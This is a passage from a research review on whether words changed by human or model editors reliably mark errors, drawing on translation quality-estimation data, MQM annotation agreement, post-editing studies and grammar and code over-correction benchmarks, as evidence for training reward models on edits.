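Here $p_o$ is the share of words with the same label from both methods, which in the best case is $1-(e-d)$. For Chinese, that gives an agreement of 62 per cent, but chance alone would give 47 per cent, so kappa can't exceed 0.29. The same calculation for all four language pairs gives:

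| Translation | Changed words that annotators also marked, at most | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian to English | 69% | 0.77 |
| Romanian to English | 59% | 0.69 |
| English to German | 34% | 0.43 |
| English to Chinese | 31% | 0.29 |

A loss that penalises all changed words equally would put at least 31 per cent of its penalty in Estonian, and at least 69 per cent in Chinese, on words the annotators accepted. The true shares are higher if the annotators marked any words that the post-editors left unchanged.

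The figures vary too much between language pairs for any one of them to be quoted as the error rate of edit-derived labels. Translation quality doesn't fully explain the variation, since raters gave the Estonian and Chinese translations similar scores. The instructions for marking errors and the post-editors also differed between the studies. Professional translators corrected the Estonian and Romanian sentences, while paid editors from the Unbabel community corrected the German and Chinese ones.

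### What models learn from each kind of label

Yang and colleagues also trained a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the tags for English to Chinese. Since both sets of tags cover the same sentences, only the labels differ. The table gives the Matthews correlation on the validation sentences:

| Training labels | Tested on post-edit tags | Tested on direct marks |
|---|---|---|
| Post-edit tags | 0.468 | 0.225 |
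| Direct marks | 0.237 | 0.458 |

The model learned both kinds of label about equally well, so the post-edit tags contain regular patterns. But the correlation drops by about half when the test uses the kind of label the model wasn't trained on. Given how many words are BAD in each set, even a perfect prediction of the post-edit tags could reach a correlation of at most 0.39 with the direct marks.

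A reward model trained on edits would learn such patterns too, and the direct marks suggest that many of them have little to do with errors.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether edit-derived labels could be cleaned up. They had a translation system translate millions of sentences, treated the existing human translations as corrections, and trained on the resulting tags before fine-tuning on direct marks. One way of cleaning the tags replaces each BAD phrase with its counterpart in the human translation and measures the change in *perplexity*, which is low for text that a language model finds predictable. If perplexity changes by less than 1, the phrase becomes OK. The other way divides the translation into grammatical phrases and marks a whole phrase as BAD if replacing it makes the sentence sufficiently more predictable. After fine-tuning, the correlations with direct marks were:

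| Labels before fine-tuning | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.386 |
| Edit-derived | 0.248 | 0.391 |
| Edit-derived, harmless changes removed | 0.275 | 0.404 |
| Whole phrases | 0.277 | 0.413 |

The uncleaned labels barely helped for Chinese and slightly hurt for German. But independent human translations differ from machine output much more than post-edits do, so this result overstates the harm that labels from real corrections would cause.

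The improvements after cleaning are small but consistent. However, perplexity measures how natural a sentence sounds, not whether it is true. In the answer about the Earth's crust, changing "iron" to "aluminum" might hardly affect perplexity, and the cleaning would then remove the BAD label from the one clear factual error. The cleaning can also leave an acceptable word labeled BAD. In the sentence about being asked to speak, replacing "asked" with "invited" changes perplexity by 10.89, so "asked" stays BAD, although the annotators had accepted it.

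Translators also preferred Yang and colleagues' approach when they scored the predicted tags from 1 to 5 on 100 sentences per language. Its tags averaged 3.47 for German and 3.81 for Chinese, compared with 2.86 and 2.96 for tags from a model trained on edit-derived labels. The paper is inconsistent about which models were compared. Its text describes a comparison between corrected and uncorrected labels in the first stage of training, while a table caption describes models fine-tuned on direct marks and on post-edit tags.

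### Quality ratings and the amount of editing

MLQE-PE supports a coarser comparison, because it also contains quality ratings from 0 to 100, which the post-editors didn't see. If people edit mainly to remove errors, heavily edited sentences should have low ratings. The table gives averages and correlations from one of the dataset's test sets, where HTER is the edit rate between a translation and its correction:

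| Translation | Average rating | Average HTER | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 69.2 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
| Pashto to English | 53.5 | 0.53 | −0.71 |
| Estonian to English | 60.1 | 0.29 | −0.61 |
| Nepali to English | 36.5 | 0.66 | −0.54 |
| Khmer to English | 46.6 | 0.65 | −0.49 |
| English to German | 82.6 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| English to Czech | 66.9 | 0.26 | −0.41 |
| Sinhala to English | 51.4 | 0.59 | −0.29 |
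| English to Chinese | 62.9 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| English to Japanese | 68.0 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

For Romanian, the correlation is about as strong as one could expect. When the Eval4NLP annotators rated the same set of translations, their ratings correlated with one another at 0.81. The figure for Estonian was 0.68. The amount of editing therefore predicts a rating nearly as well as another person's rating does. (The comparison flatters editing a little, because MLQE-PE averages several ratings per sentence, which reduces their noise.)

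The weaker correlations have more than one possible cause. Most German translations were good and had similar ratings, which left little variation for the edit rate to predict. The average Chinese edit rate of 0.23 is hard to reconcile with training data in which the post-editors changed more than half of the words. Different sentences, units of text or treatment of shifts could explain some of this discrepancy, but the correlation of −0.21 deserves little weight until someone explains it.

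A translation can get a low rating with few edits, like the one with the mistranslated prison "bars", or a high rating with many edits, like the accurate but heavily rewritten sentence about two fighters. Only the second case is a problem for credit assignment, because the diff penalises wording the raters found acceptable. The first is what a good diff should produce when one wrong word ruins a sentence. A weak correlation between ratings and edit rates can reflect both cases, so it doesn't show by itself that the edits are in the wrong places.

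### Why the WMT competitions changed their labels

The organisers of the WMT competitions have gradually replaced post-edit tags with *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a scheme in which trained annotators highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted MQM for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) and had professional translators annotate the output of leading systems. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, such as a wrong meaning, and 1 point for a minor error, or 0.1 if the minor error is in punctuation. Purely subjective objections carry no penalty.

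The change took several years:

| Year | Labels in the quality-estimation competition |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A separate MQM task alongside word-level tags |
| 2020 | A word-level task named after "post-editing effort" |
| 2022 | MQM for three language pairs, post-edit tags for the others |
| 2023 | Word-level tags from MQM for three pairs and from post-edits for two, plus a new task with error spans and severities |
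| 2024 | MQM error spans in place of OK and BAD tags |

The dates for the earlier years come from WMT's *Results on the Quality Estimation Shared Task* for 2019 and its page of the same title for 2020. WMT later described 2022 as the first year these competitions used MQM, which overlooks the 2019 task. The 2024 entry comes from WMT's task description, and the 2023 division of language pairs comes from WMT's *Results of the Quality Estimation Shared Task 2023* (2023).

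Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, write that WMT made the change because ratings and post-edits can obscure where an error is and how much it matters, and because MQM had proved more trustworthy in WMT's competition for translation metrics. The change also had a practical motive, so it was only partly a judgement on post-edit tags. WMT's *QE shared task 2023 Task 1* (2023) lists shared data and a shared annotation scheme among the organisers' aims, so that researchers could enter the same system in both competitions.

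In 2022, the organisers also stopped tagging gaps. Instead, they tagged the word after any missing words as BAD and added an extra token at the end to mark omissions there. Edit-derived labels need this adjustment to agree with the advantage.

The labels still included matters of taste after the change to MQM, because the binary tags treat highlighted words of every severity and category as BAD. In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German data, only 12.1 per cent of the errors were major, while awkward style made up 14.6 per cent and punctuation 20.3 per cent. *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Blain, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the English-to-German errors in its test data were minor. A developer who uses MQM marks as penalties should keep the severities, so that a clumsy phrase doesn't get the same penalty as a reversed meaning.

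### How well do expert annotators agree?

Direct marks are noisy too, so a disagreement between a mark and an edit doesn't prove that the edit was unnecessary. In the Eval4NLP data, the average kappa between two annotators for words in the translation was 0.67 for Romanian and 0.45 for Estonian. Zerva and colleagues had annotators follow similar guidelines for translations into Yoruba and measured 0.38. For detailed MQM annotation, Fomicheva and colleagues cite earlier figures of 0.25 to 0.34.

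Annotators also differ in strictness. Freitag and colleagues gave six professionals similar amounts of output from the same systems. For Chinese to English, the most lenient annotator averaged 3.50 penalty points per segment and the strictest 6.27. Their scheme lets annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so in a very bad translation some wrong words go unmarked.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, measured agreement on the exact position of errors. They compared the characters that two annotators highlighted. A character that both highlighted scores 1 point if they chose the same severity and half a point if they didn't. If the two highlighted $M_1$ and $M_2$ characters and scored $S$ points, then

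$$F_1=\frac{2S}{M_1+M_2}$$

Two professionals working independently averaged only 0.31 to 0.32 for Chinese to English and 0.32 to 0.35 for English to German. Because of the half points, the overlap in position alone could be up to twice as high.

One expert's marks match another's with an $F_1$ of only about 0.35, so edit-derived labels that reached 0.35 against one expert's marks would match them about as well as a second expert does. The totals in HJQE allow an $F_1$ of up to 0.51 for German and 0.47 for Chinese when severity is ignored, so they can't show that edits locate errors less reliably than a second annotator would. There is much stronger evidence that post-editors change many more words than annotators mark.

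Perhaps annotators simply overlook errors that post-editors fix. Riley and colleagues tested how much a first pass misses by giving completed annotations back to the same person or to a different one. The percentages are relative to the number of errors in the first pass:

| Translation and reviewer | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, same person | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
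| Chinese to English, different person | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| English to German, same person | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| English to German, different person | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |

Even people reviewing their own annotations added about three or four times as many error marks as they deleted. Direct marks therefore seem to be incomplete more often than wrong. Reviewing also raised the agreement between separate groups of annotators, but it was still low, at most 0.37 for Chinese to English and 0.39 for English to German.

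However, reviewers don't catch every false error. Riley and colleagues inserted false major errors where none of three annotators had found anything. Reviewers left 12.8 per cent of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8 per cent for English to German, and one reviewer kept 78.8 per cent. The median reviewer kept fewer, at 8.8 and 13.5 per cent, so a few trusting reviewers account for many of the false errors that remained.

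Marks from a language model could be a cheaper alternative to both corrections and human marks. Riley and colleagues also had people review marks from two automatic systems, based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The reviewers deleted 25 to 29 per cent of these marks, only slightly more than they deleted from other people's work. But human annotators had found 2.7 times as many errors in their first pass as the systems had. With models of that generation, a penalty on the marked words would usually have fallen on real errors but would have missed most of them.

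The re-annotation figures also allow a rough check on the gap between marks and edits. After deletions and additions, a review by a different person increased the number of errors by about 34 per cent in both language pairs. If the direct marks in the earlier studies were incomplete to the same degree, and the number of marked words grew in proportion, the results would be:

| Translation | Words marked after review | Words changed by post-editors | Marked words as a share of changed words |
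|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian to English | 24% | 26% | 93% |
| Romanian to English | 17% | 22% | 79% |
| English to German | 13% | 28% | 46% |
| English to Chinese | 22% | 54% | 41% |

Overlooked errors could thus explain most of the gap in Estonian, where majority voting also discarded every word that only one annotator highlighted. They can't plausibly explain it in German or Chinese, where annotators would still accept more than half of the changed words. The adjustment favors the edit-derived labels, because it assumes that all the newly found errors are in words the post-editors changed, and because HJQE already required two people to agree on each sentence.

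These comparisons all concern translation, where the source text limits what an editor can reasonably change. Editors are freer to rewrite a chatbot's answer, so the share of changed words that contain no error could easily be larger there.

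## How human editors differ in what they change

If changed words mark errors, competent editors who correct the same text should mostly change the same words. Comparing several corrections of one text can therefore check edit-derived labels without anyone having to mark errors. If most editors leave a word alone, it probably isn't an obvious mistake. Agreement on a change is weaker evidence, because editors with the same taste may all change a word that wasn't wrong.

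### How much each editor changes

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, recruited 42 professional translators to work on machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Thirty of them edited and the other twelve judged quality. In the main task, twelve editors per language corrected the same 325 passages from social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Three of the twelve saw the plain translation, and the other nine saw it with possible errors highlighted. The table shows what percentage of the characters each editor without highlights changed, with the editors named by their speed in an earlier trial:

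| Editor | Italian, biomedical | Italian, social media | Dutch, biomedical | Dutch, social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 14 | 19 | 32 |
| Slow | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 |

On the Dutch biomedical texts, one professional changed more than nine times as much as another. With severity left out, that difference alone limits the overlap between their edits to an $F_1$ of 2 × 2/(2 + 19), or 0.19.

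Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, measured the overlap in edits among six editors per language, none of whom had seen highlights. The average $F_1$ was 0.41 (range 0.34 to 0.47). If two editors change the same number of words, an $F_1$ of 0.41 means that each changed 41 per cent of the words the other changed.

The paper's random baseline of 0.27 makes the agreement look weaker than it is. Random scores reach 0.27 only because the method uses the most favourable cut-off, which amounts to marking nearly every word. If editors each changed a random 17 per cent of the words, about the average in these data, their $F_1$ would be only about 0.17. Real editors agree much more than that. They also seem to agree at least as well as the experts who marked errors for Riley and colleagues, although those experts' scores also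 depended on severity. So a low overlap between editors doesn't prove that their edits are mostly a matter of taste.

*QE4PE* itself reports a much higher average agreement, 73 per cent, on edited characters between editors in different conditions. It gives no formula for this figure, which is hard to reconcile with an $F_1$ of 0.41, so the $F_1$ deserves more weight.

Editors can agree about an error and still produce very different labels, as one sentence from the Italian data shows. The source is about why people "jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps", and the machine translation was "devono fare un salto in più", literally "have to make one more jump". One editor replaced only "salto" with "passaggio", a step. Another replaced six words with an Italian idiom about somersaults. A third rewrote the opening as "E allora mi chiedo: perché gli utenti iPhone si affannano tanto" ("and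 so I ask myself: why do iPhone users struggle so much"). For the third correction, a shortest edit script marks ten of the 14 original words as removed, including "perché", which the editor had kept. All three editors removed "salto", but if each removed word counts equally, it receives all of the penalty in the first correction and a tenth of it in the third.

Editors also disagree about whether a sentence needs any change. In *This translation is not too bad* (Koponen, 2013), eleven native speakers of Finnish chose the best of three machine translations for each of 139 short English sentences and edited it if necessary. All eleven chose the same translation for 78 sentences, and for 44 of those they all accepted it unedited. For 33 of the other 34, at least one person edited the translation and at least one accepted it as it was. The sentences were simple and the translations mostly good,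 so obvious errors were presumably rare. With worse translations, the editors would probably have agreed more often that a change was needed.

The Slovak benchmark *skLEP* (2025) includes a similar test. Annotators judged 30 translated samples that a native speaker had marked as needing post-editing and 30 that the speaker had accepted. They agreed with the speaker on 29 of the accepted samples but on only 14 of those marked for post-editing.

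Comparing what editors change requires more than one edit of the same text. Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) employed 18 professional translators for six languages in *DivEMT*, but the dataset has only one post-edit of each translation, so it can't show which changes a second editor would have made.

### The same place, a different repair

Agreement on where an error is and agreement on how to repair it are separate questions. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, give an example in which five translation students all changed the same phrase and no two repaired it alike. The English source promises to publish readers' names "unless you ask us not to". The Finnish machine translation says "pyydätte meitä olemaan", roughly "you ask us to be", which reverses the meaning and leaves the phrase unfinished. A word-level diff labels its three words as follows:

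| Student's repair, in English | pyydätte ("ask") | meitä ("us") | olemaan ("to be") |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: you ask that we not use it | OK | BAD | BAD |
| B: you specifically forbid it | BAD | BAD | BAD |
| C: you ask us not to publish | BAD | OK | OK |
| D: you forbid it | BAD | BAD | BAD |
| E: you ask us without using | OK | OK | BAD |

Student C made the most direct repair, completing the phrase by inserting the missing word after "olemaan". C also changed the verb from the plural "you" to the singular, a matter of politeness, so the only original word labelled BAD was acceptable. Training that penalised removed words would give a model no information about the error from this correction. Student E's repair is ungrammatical but has the most plausible labels.

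Idioms produce the most variety. For "This apple is not too bad", Koponen's eleven editors wrote ten different Finnish sentences. But disagreement about the repair isn't inevitable. In 21 of the 33 sentences that some editors had changed and others had accepted, only one edited version exists, so everyone who made a change made the same one. (In some of these sentences, perhaps only one person did.)

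Grammar correction has the same difficulty, because most faulty sentences, like "The results of the study shows", have several valid corrections. The labels depend even more on whether the editor should make *minimal edits*, which only repair the grammar, or *fluency edits*, which make the sentence sound natural. For example, a minimal correction of "I have a big interest about birds since childhood" is "I have had a big interest in birds since childhood", and a fluent one is "I have loved birds since I was a child". The minimal correction marks only "about" as BAD, out of nine original words. The fluent one marks five words, because it also penalises "a big interest" and "childhood", which are correct English.

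### Necessary and preferential edits

Koponen and Salmi also counted how many edits were necessary. Their five students corrected a 385-word text from the BBC's website, which three machine translation systems had translated into Finnish. The students were instructed to do *light post-editing*, which meant using as much of the machine's text as possible, conveying the right meaning in correct grammar, and changing sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. Their edit rates still ranged from 26 to 50 per cent.

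An edit counted as necessary if the sentence would otherwise have been incomprehensible, ungrammatical or inaccurate. By this standard, 397 of the 679 word edits were necessary, 271 (40 per cent) were unnecessary and 11 were mixed. The paper reports 34 and 38 per cent because it counts only the unnecessary edits that were also correct, and divides them by all edits in one place and by correct edits in another. Of the 271 unnecessary edits, 36 introduced an error.

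The standard is strict, and two choices in particular raise the share of edits counted as unnecessary. Koponen and Salmi ignored consistency across sentences, so an edit that made the whole text address the reader in the same way counted as unnecessary. When one change forced another, the second also counted as unnecessary if a different first change would have avoided it. They judged the edits themselves and discussed doubtful cases, so there is no independent measure of how reliable their decisions were.

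Other counts are lower. Koponen and Salmi cite a study by de Almeida (2013) in which 16 to 25 per cent of the cases were preferential, depending on the language. De Almeida used a similar definition, a change to a sentence that was already grammatical and accurate. The share also depends on which system produced the translation. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019) extended the Finnish experiment to 33 students in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* and found significant differences between the systems, with a particularly large number of unnecessary edits to the rule-based system's output.

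Hiring more experienced editors might not prevent unnecessary edits. In *Investigating post-editing*, Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021) compared experienced and novice translators working from English into Greek and found that the experienced ones tended to overcorrect neural machine translations. The translators in Kreutzer and colleagues' study also sometimes rewrote sentences that were already adequate and fluent.

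The kind of edit matters for credit assignment. In Koponen and Salmi's data, 84 per cent of insertions, 70 per cent of changes to a word's form and 67 per cent of word substitutions were necessary. But 70 per cent of deletions and 80 per cent of word-order changes were unnecessary. Most of the deletions removed personal pronouns, which are optional in Finnish. These figures imply that about 74 per cent of the words the students added or substituted belonged to necessary edits, compared with about 55 per cent of the words they removed or replaced. For this text, rewarding the new words would therefore have been safer than penalising the old ones.

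### What highlights do to the edits

A developer could try to direct editors to errors by highlighting them in advance. Sarti and colleagues tested three kinds of highlight in *QE4PE*. *Consensus* highlights cover text that at least two of three earlier editors had changed. *Detector* highlights come from XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on human error marks. *Uncertainty* highlights mark where the translation model's own probabilities vary most when parts of the network are switched off at random.

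To separate the accuracy of the highlights from their influence, Sarti and colleagues also compared them with the work of editors who hadn't seen any. The table gives the percentage of characters changed inside the highlights and elsewhere. The figures for the remaining text follow from the ratios in the paper:

| Highlights | Inside, shown | Inside, hidden | Elsewhere, shown | Elsewhere, hidden |
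|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 37 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Italian, detector | 28 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Dutch, consensus | 26 | 28 | 6 | 11 |
| Dutch, detector | 24 | 28 | 7 | 12 |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20 | 22 | 8 | 12 |

Editors changed highlighted text more often than other text even when they couldn't see the highlights, so all three kinds of highlight mark text that editors tend to change. Showing the highlights had opposite effects in the two languages. Italian editors changed about twice as much of the highlighted text when they could see the highlights, but they also changed far more of the rest. Dutch editors changed about as much of the highlighted text as they did without seeing the highlights, and less of the rest, which is what a developer would want.

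Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference. Individual habits could also explain it, because each condition had only three editors per language. The Dutch group without highlights included the person who changed 19 and 32 per cent of the two kinds of text. The other two editors in that group averaged about 9 per cent, roughly the same as the editors with highlights. The apparent restraint of the editors with highlights may therefore be largely due to one heavy editor in the other group.

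Sarti and colleagues didn't match individual edits with annotated errors, so their data don't give the share of edits that repaired one. They did have professionals annotate 148 passages before and after editing. These translations contained 150 errors in Italian and 134 in Dutch. The table sets the errors that remained, averaged over the editors in each condition, beside the share of all text they changed in the main task:

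| Highlights shown | Italian, text changed | Italian, errors left | Dutch, text changed | Dutch, errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 98 | 14% | 101 |
| Consensus | 12% | 44 | 10% | 120 |
| Detector | 16% | 99 | 9% | 134 |
| Uncertainty | 13% | 119 | 11% | 84 |

Editors who changed more text did not reliably leave fewer errors. The Italian editors with uncertainty highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without highlights, but left more errors. In Dutch, the editors with detector highlights ended with as many errors as the machine translation had, although fewer were major. Professionals often disagree about what counts as an error, so small differences in these counts mean little. Still, the weak relation between the amount of editing and the number of errors removed is hard to explain if edits mostly repair errors.

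Sarti and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on such judgments. They planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as a removed negation, swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms. Professional editors fixed 44 per cent of them without highlights and 60 to 63 per cent with highlights. Where an editor missed an error, the diff would label a false number or a missing "not" as acceptable.

### Stricter instructions, several editors and error categories

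Stricter instructions are the easiest remedy. The Finnish students had clear instructions and had discussed light post-editing in class, but 40 per cent of their edits were unnecessary. The study had no comparison group without instructions, so the share might have been higher without them. Koponen and Salmi cite a study of three trainees who understood the rules about grammar and meaning but differed in how they interpreted the rules about style. Koponen and Salmi recommend more detailed training. A narrower task, like the one Yu and colleagues gave their annotators, may work better.

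However, editors who make fewer changes can also miss more errors. Of the five students, the one who changed the fewest words had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, 64 per cent, but also accounted for more than half of the errors that the students failed to correct.

Another remedy is to keep a label only if several editors changed the same word. A simple calculation shows why this might help. Suppose 10 per cent of words are wrong, each editor changes 60 per cent of the wrong words and 10 per cent of the good ones, and the editors decide independently:

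| Words labelled BAD | Share that are really wrong | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by one given editor | 40% | 60% |
| Changed by at least two of three | 72% | 65% |
| Changed by all three | 96% | 22% |

Requiring two of three editors to agree on a change improves the labels without losing errors, whereas requiring all three to agree loses most of the errors. But if editors find fewer than half of the errors, as they did with the planted errors, a two-of-three vote finds fewer than a single editor does. If the editors share a taste, their decisions aren't independent, so voting keeps their common preferences.

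The real data show the same pattern, though less clearly. Of the text that new editors changed without seeing highlights, 55 per cent in Italian and 40 per cent in Dutch lay in the consensus spans, compared with 18 and 19 per cent for random highlights. The consensus spans also covered 11 of the 13 planted errors in Dutch, but only five in Italian. In a separate analysis of the same editors, Sarti and colleagues scored each word by how many people had changed it. The predictions of automatic error detectors correlated more strongly with these counts when more editors were included, which suggests that the counts are less noisy than one person's edits. Sarti and colleagues therefore recommend using several sets of annotations to evaluate error detectors, and the same argument applies to training labels.

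Counting votes word by word also works poorly when editors agree on an error but repair different words. In the Finnish phrase about publishing names, a simple majority marks all three words as BAD, while a threshold of four out of five marks only "olemaan". Developers could compare whole changed spans instead, but these would include harmless words between the real mistakes.

The third remedy is to ask editors why they made each change. In the quality assessment for *QE4PE*, annotators marked errors with MQM categories and severities and proposed a correction for each. The guidelines include a "neutral" severity for acceptable wording that differs from the annotator's own preference. With training data in this format, a developer could penalise a mistranslation and ignore a synonym. Koponen and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating corrections as well as collecting them from several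 people. Neither study trains a language model on such data, so the benefit remains untested. Annotators may also disagree about the categories.

A developer can filter edits by type even if nobody has categorised them by hand. In Koponen and Salmi's data, ignoring pure deletions would raise the share of necessary edits among the penalised words from about 55 to about 69 per cent. But this rule works because Finnish pronouns are optional. In another language or kind of text, deletions might be the best evidence of an error, for example when an editor removes a mention of an object that isn't in the image.

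### When the taste is what the model should learn

Filtering out preferential edits may discard useful information, since a model should arguably learn how its users like to write. The Finnish text partly supports this argument. The machine translation switched between the singular and plural "you", and Koponen and Salmi counted edits that made the forms match as unnecessary. But a publisher might want an editor to make the form of address consistent, and Koponen and Salmi accept that consistency would matter more in full post-editing.

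Koponen also reports cases in which editors preferred an expression strongly enough to choose a faulty translation that contained it. This may have happened with a question about whether "his daughter" wants to go to a museum. Three of the eleven editors repaired a translation with several errors instead of accepting a usable one that had a different verb for "want". A model that learned to use the three editors' verb could save them work, but it might annoy the six who accepted the usable version unchanged.

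The reply is therefore strongest when one person's edits train a model for that person. Kreutzer and colleagues' translators agreed more closely with their own earlier corrections than with one another's, which fits the idea that each had stable habits, at least in how much they changed. Pooling many people's edits mixes these habits. If half of the editors replace the singular "you" with the plural and the other half do the reverse, their pooled edits contain no consistent preference for a token-level reward to learn.

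*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that annotators can differ because of their backgrounds or because several answers are plausible, and not only because some work poorly. It cites methods that train on the whole distribution of labels or model each annotator separately. With corrections, modeling each editor separately would mean giving the reward model the editor's identity, so that it could learn one person's taste without applying it to everyone. The editor's identity still wouldn't show which of that person's changes concern facts. If a user always replaced "begin" with "start" but sometimes missed a wrong number, the model would learn to give the verb more weight than the number.

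## How language models behave as editors

Using a language model is much cheaper than hiring several human editors or asking each editor for reasons. Guo and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's 17,333 revisions for FIGA cost $21.45, about an eighth of a cent each. But one model then edits every answer, so its habits recur throughout the training data.

### What ChatGPT changed for FIGA

ChatGPT was prompted to keep the edit distance low, but its revisions still differed from Alpaca's answers by 39.4 edits on average, compared with 75.7 for the existing answers. ChatGPT's output averaged 143 tokens per example, so the edits came to more than a quarter of a revision's length, if both were measured in the same kind of token.

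Before revising an answer, ChatGPT compared it with the existing answer and chose its worst fault from a list of four. The choice determined the next instruction:

| Fault | Instruction for the revision |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate content | Replace it with accurate content from the existing answer |
| Missing detail | Add detail from the existing answer and, if necessary, swap synonymous content for that answer's version |
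| Poor structure | Rephrase the answer using the existing answer's structure |
| Anything else, such as harmful or off-topic content | No prompt printed |

Only the first instruction is about false statements. The second explicitly allows preferential edits, and the third can mark a correct sentence as changed because it moved. Guo and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT chose each fault, but they asked three people to look for the same faults in Alpaca's answers to 20 test prompts. Seven answers lacked detail, four were inaccurate and one was badly structured. If the training answers were similar, most of the revisions were made under the second and third instructions, where a removed word need not be wrong. However, 20 answers is a very small sample, and Guo and colleagues had selected the training prompts for especially poor answers.

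### Grammar correction with and without restraint

In research on grammar correction, *over-correction* means changing text that was already acceptable. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, measured it for seven models on essays by learners of English. Their plain prompt asks the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. A stricter one demands minimal edits and forbids paraphrasing. The table gives precision and recall for two of the models. The last three columns follow from those figures and show what happens for every 100 edits in the annotators' reference corrections:

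| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Reference edits made | Other edits made | Reference edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain | 57.6 | 51.1 | 51 | 38 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, minimal | 70.2 | 30.7 | 31 | 13 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, minimal with examples and a list of error types | 66.5 | 41.3 | 41 | 21 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain | 45.3 | 46.9 | 47 | 57 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B, minimal | 56.4 | 27.6 | 28 | 21 | 72 |
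| Qwen3-8B, minimal with examples | 58.1 | 30.1 | 30 | 22 | 70 |

The stricter prompt removed about two-thirds of Opus's extra edits but two-fifths of its useful ones. It lowered recall by 6 to 22 points across all seven models. Adding eight sample corrections recovered part of this loss for most models. The list of 25 error types helped only Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The right prompt depends on the loss. FIGA gives unchanged words no weight, so the model simply doesn't learn from an error the editor overlooks, whereas an unneeded edit penalises correct text. A strict prompt therefore suits FIGA. Supervised fine-tuning on the whole correction and SALT both make the words the editor kept more likely, so overlooked errors also do harm because the model becomes more likely to repeat them.

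The column of other edits overstates the problem, because an edit the annotators didn't make may still be a valid correction. With its longest prompt, Opus's precision never exceeded 70.0 on these essays but reached 78.6 on a separate test set.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results on that test set. Its precision was 53.3 with the plain prompt, 74.1 with the minimal-edit prompt, examples and error list, and 82.3 with a prompt that Karpo and Chernodub had tuned on a smaller Gemini model. The second and third figures are for batches of 15 sentences. The last figure matches the precision of a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, but nearly a fifth of each model's edits were still absent from the reference. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes the Gemma model's training schedule, which gradually raises the share of examples that need no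 correction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro edited fewer sentences when it received them in a large batch. It left 33.8 per cent untouched when it received one sentence at a time, and 50.5 per cent when it received 120 at once. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input leaves less attention for each word, but they didn't test this. The model also left more awkward phrasing in place in large batches, which matters only if the developer wants to use the corrections to teach fluency.

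### Unneeded changes in code

Code allows a cleaner measurement, because a researcher can break a working program and therefore know a small repair in advance. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions. Half of the functions need only a single changed token. Let $C$ be the broken function, $G$ the original working one and $M$ the model's repair. The excess editing is

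$$E=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer function. Across 50 model settings, the average excess among repairs that passed the tests was 0.195. In a function of 100 tokens with a one-token bug, an excess of that size means about 20 unneeded edits beside the one that matters, provided the repair doesn't change the length.

Adding a prompt instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average to 0.131 and raised the share of passing repairs by 2.3 points. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits with or without the instruction. Extra reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others, and larger models in the same family didn't consistently edit less.

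In one case, the bug was an off-by-one boundary error, and changing one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types and handled missing values. A loss like FIGA's would reward all 60 inserted lines. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 heavily edited repairs from five leading models, using categories that GPT-5.5 devised. In 64 per cent the model added broad checks or fallbacks, in 63 per cent it solved the task again instead of patching the code, and in 35 per cent it changed what the function returns or affects. A person audited 100 such repairs and found unnecessary edits in 82 per cent of the clear cases. The other clear cases were valid alternative repairs, so a large diff isn't always evidence of over-editing.

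*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures the same behaviour in lines. To judge the repair of one bug, it inserts the model's edits for that bug into an otherwise correct program and runs the tests. Recall is the share of bugs repaired. Precision is the share of edited lines that were needed, with a small tolerance. These are the results, in per cent, for bugs that span several lines:

| Model | Programs that pass all tests | Precision | Recall |
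|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 65.3 | 50.5 | 62.7 |
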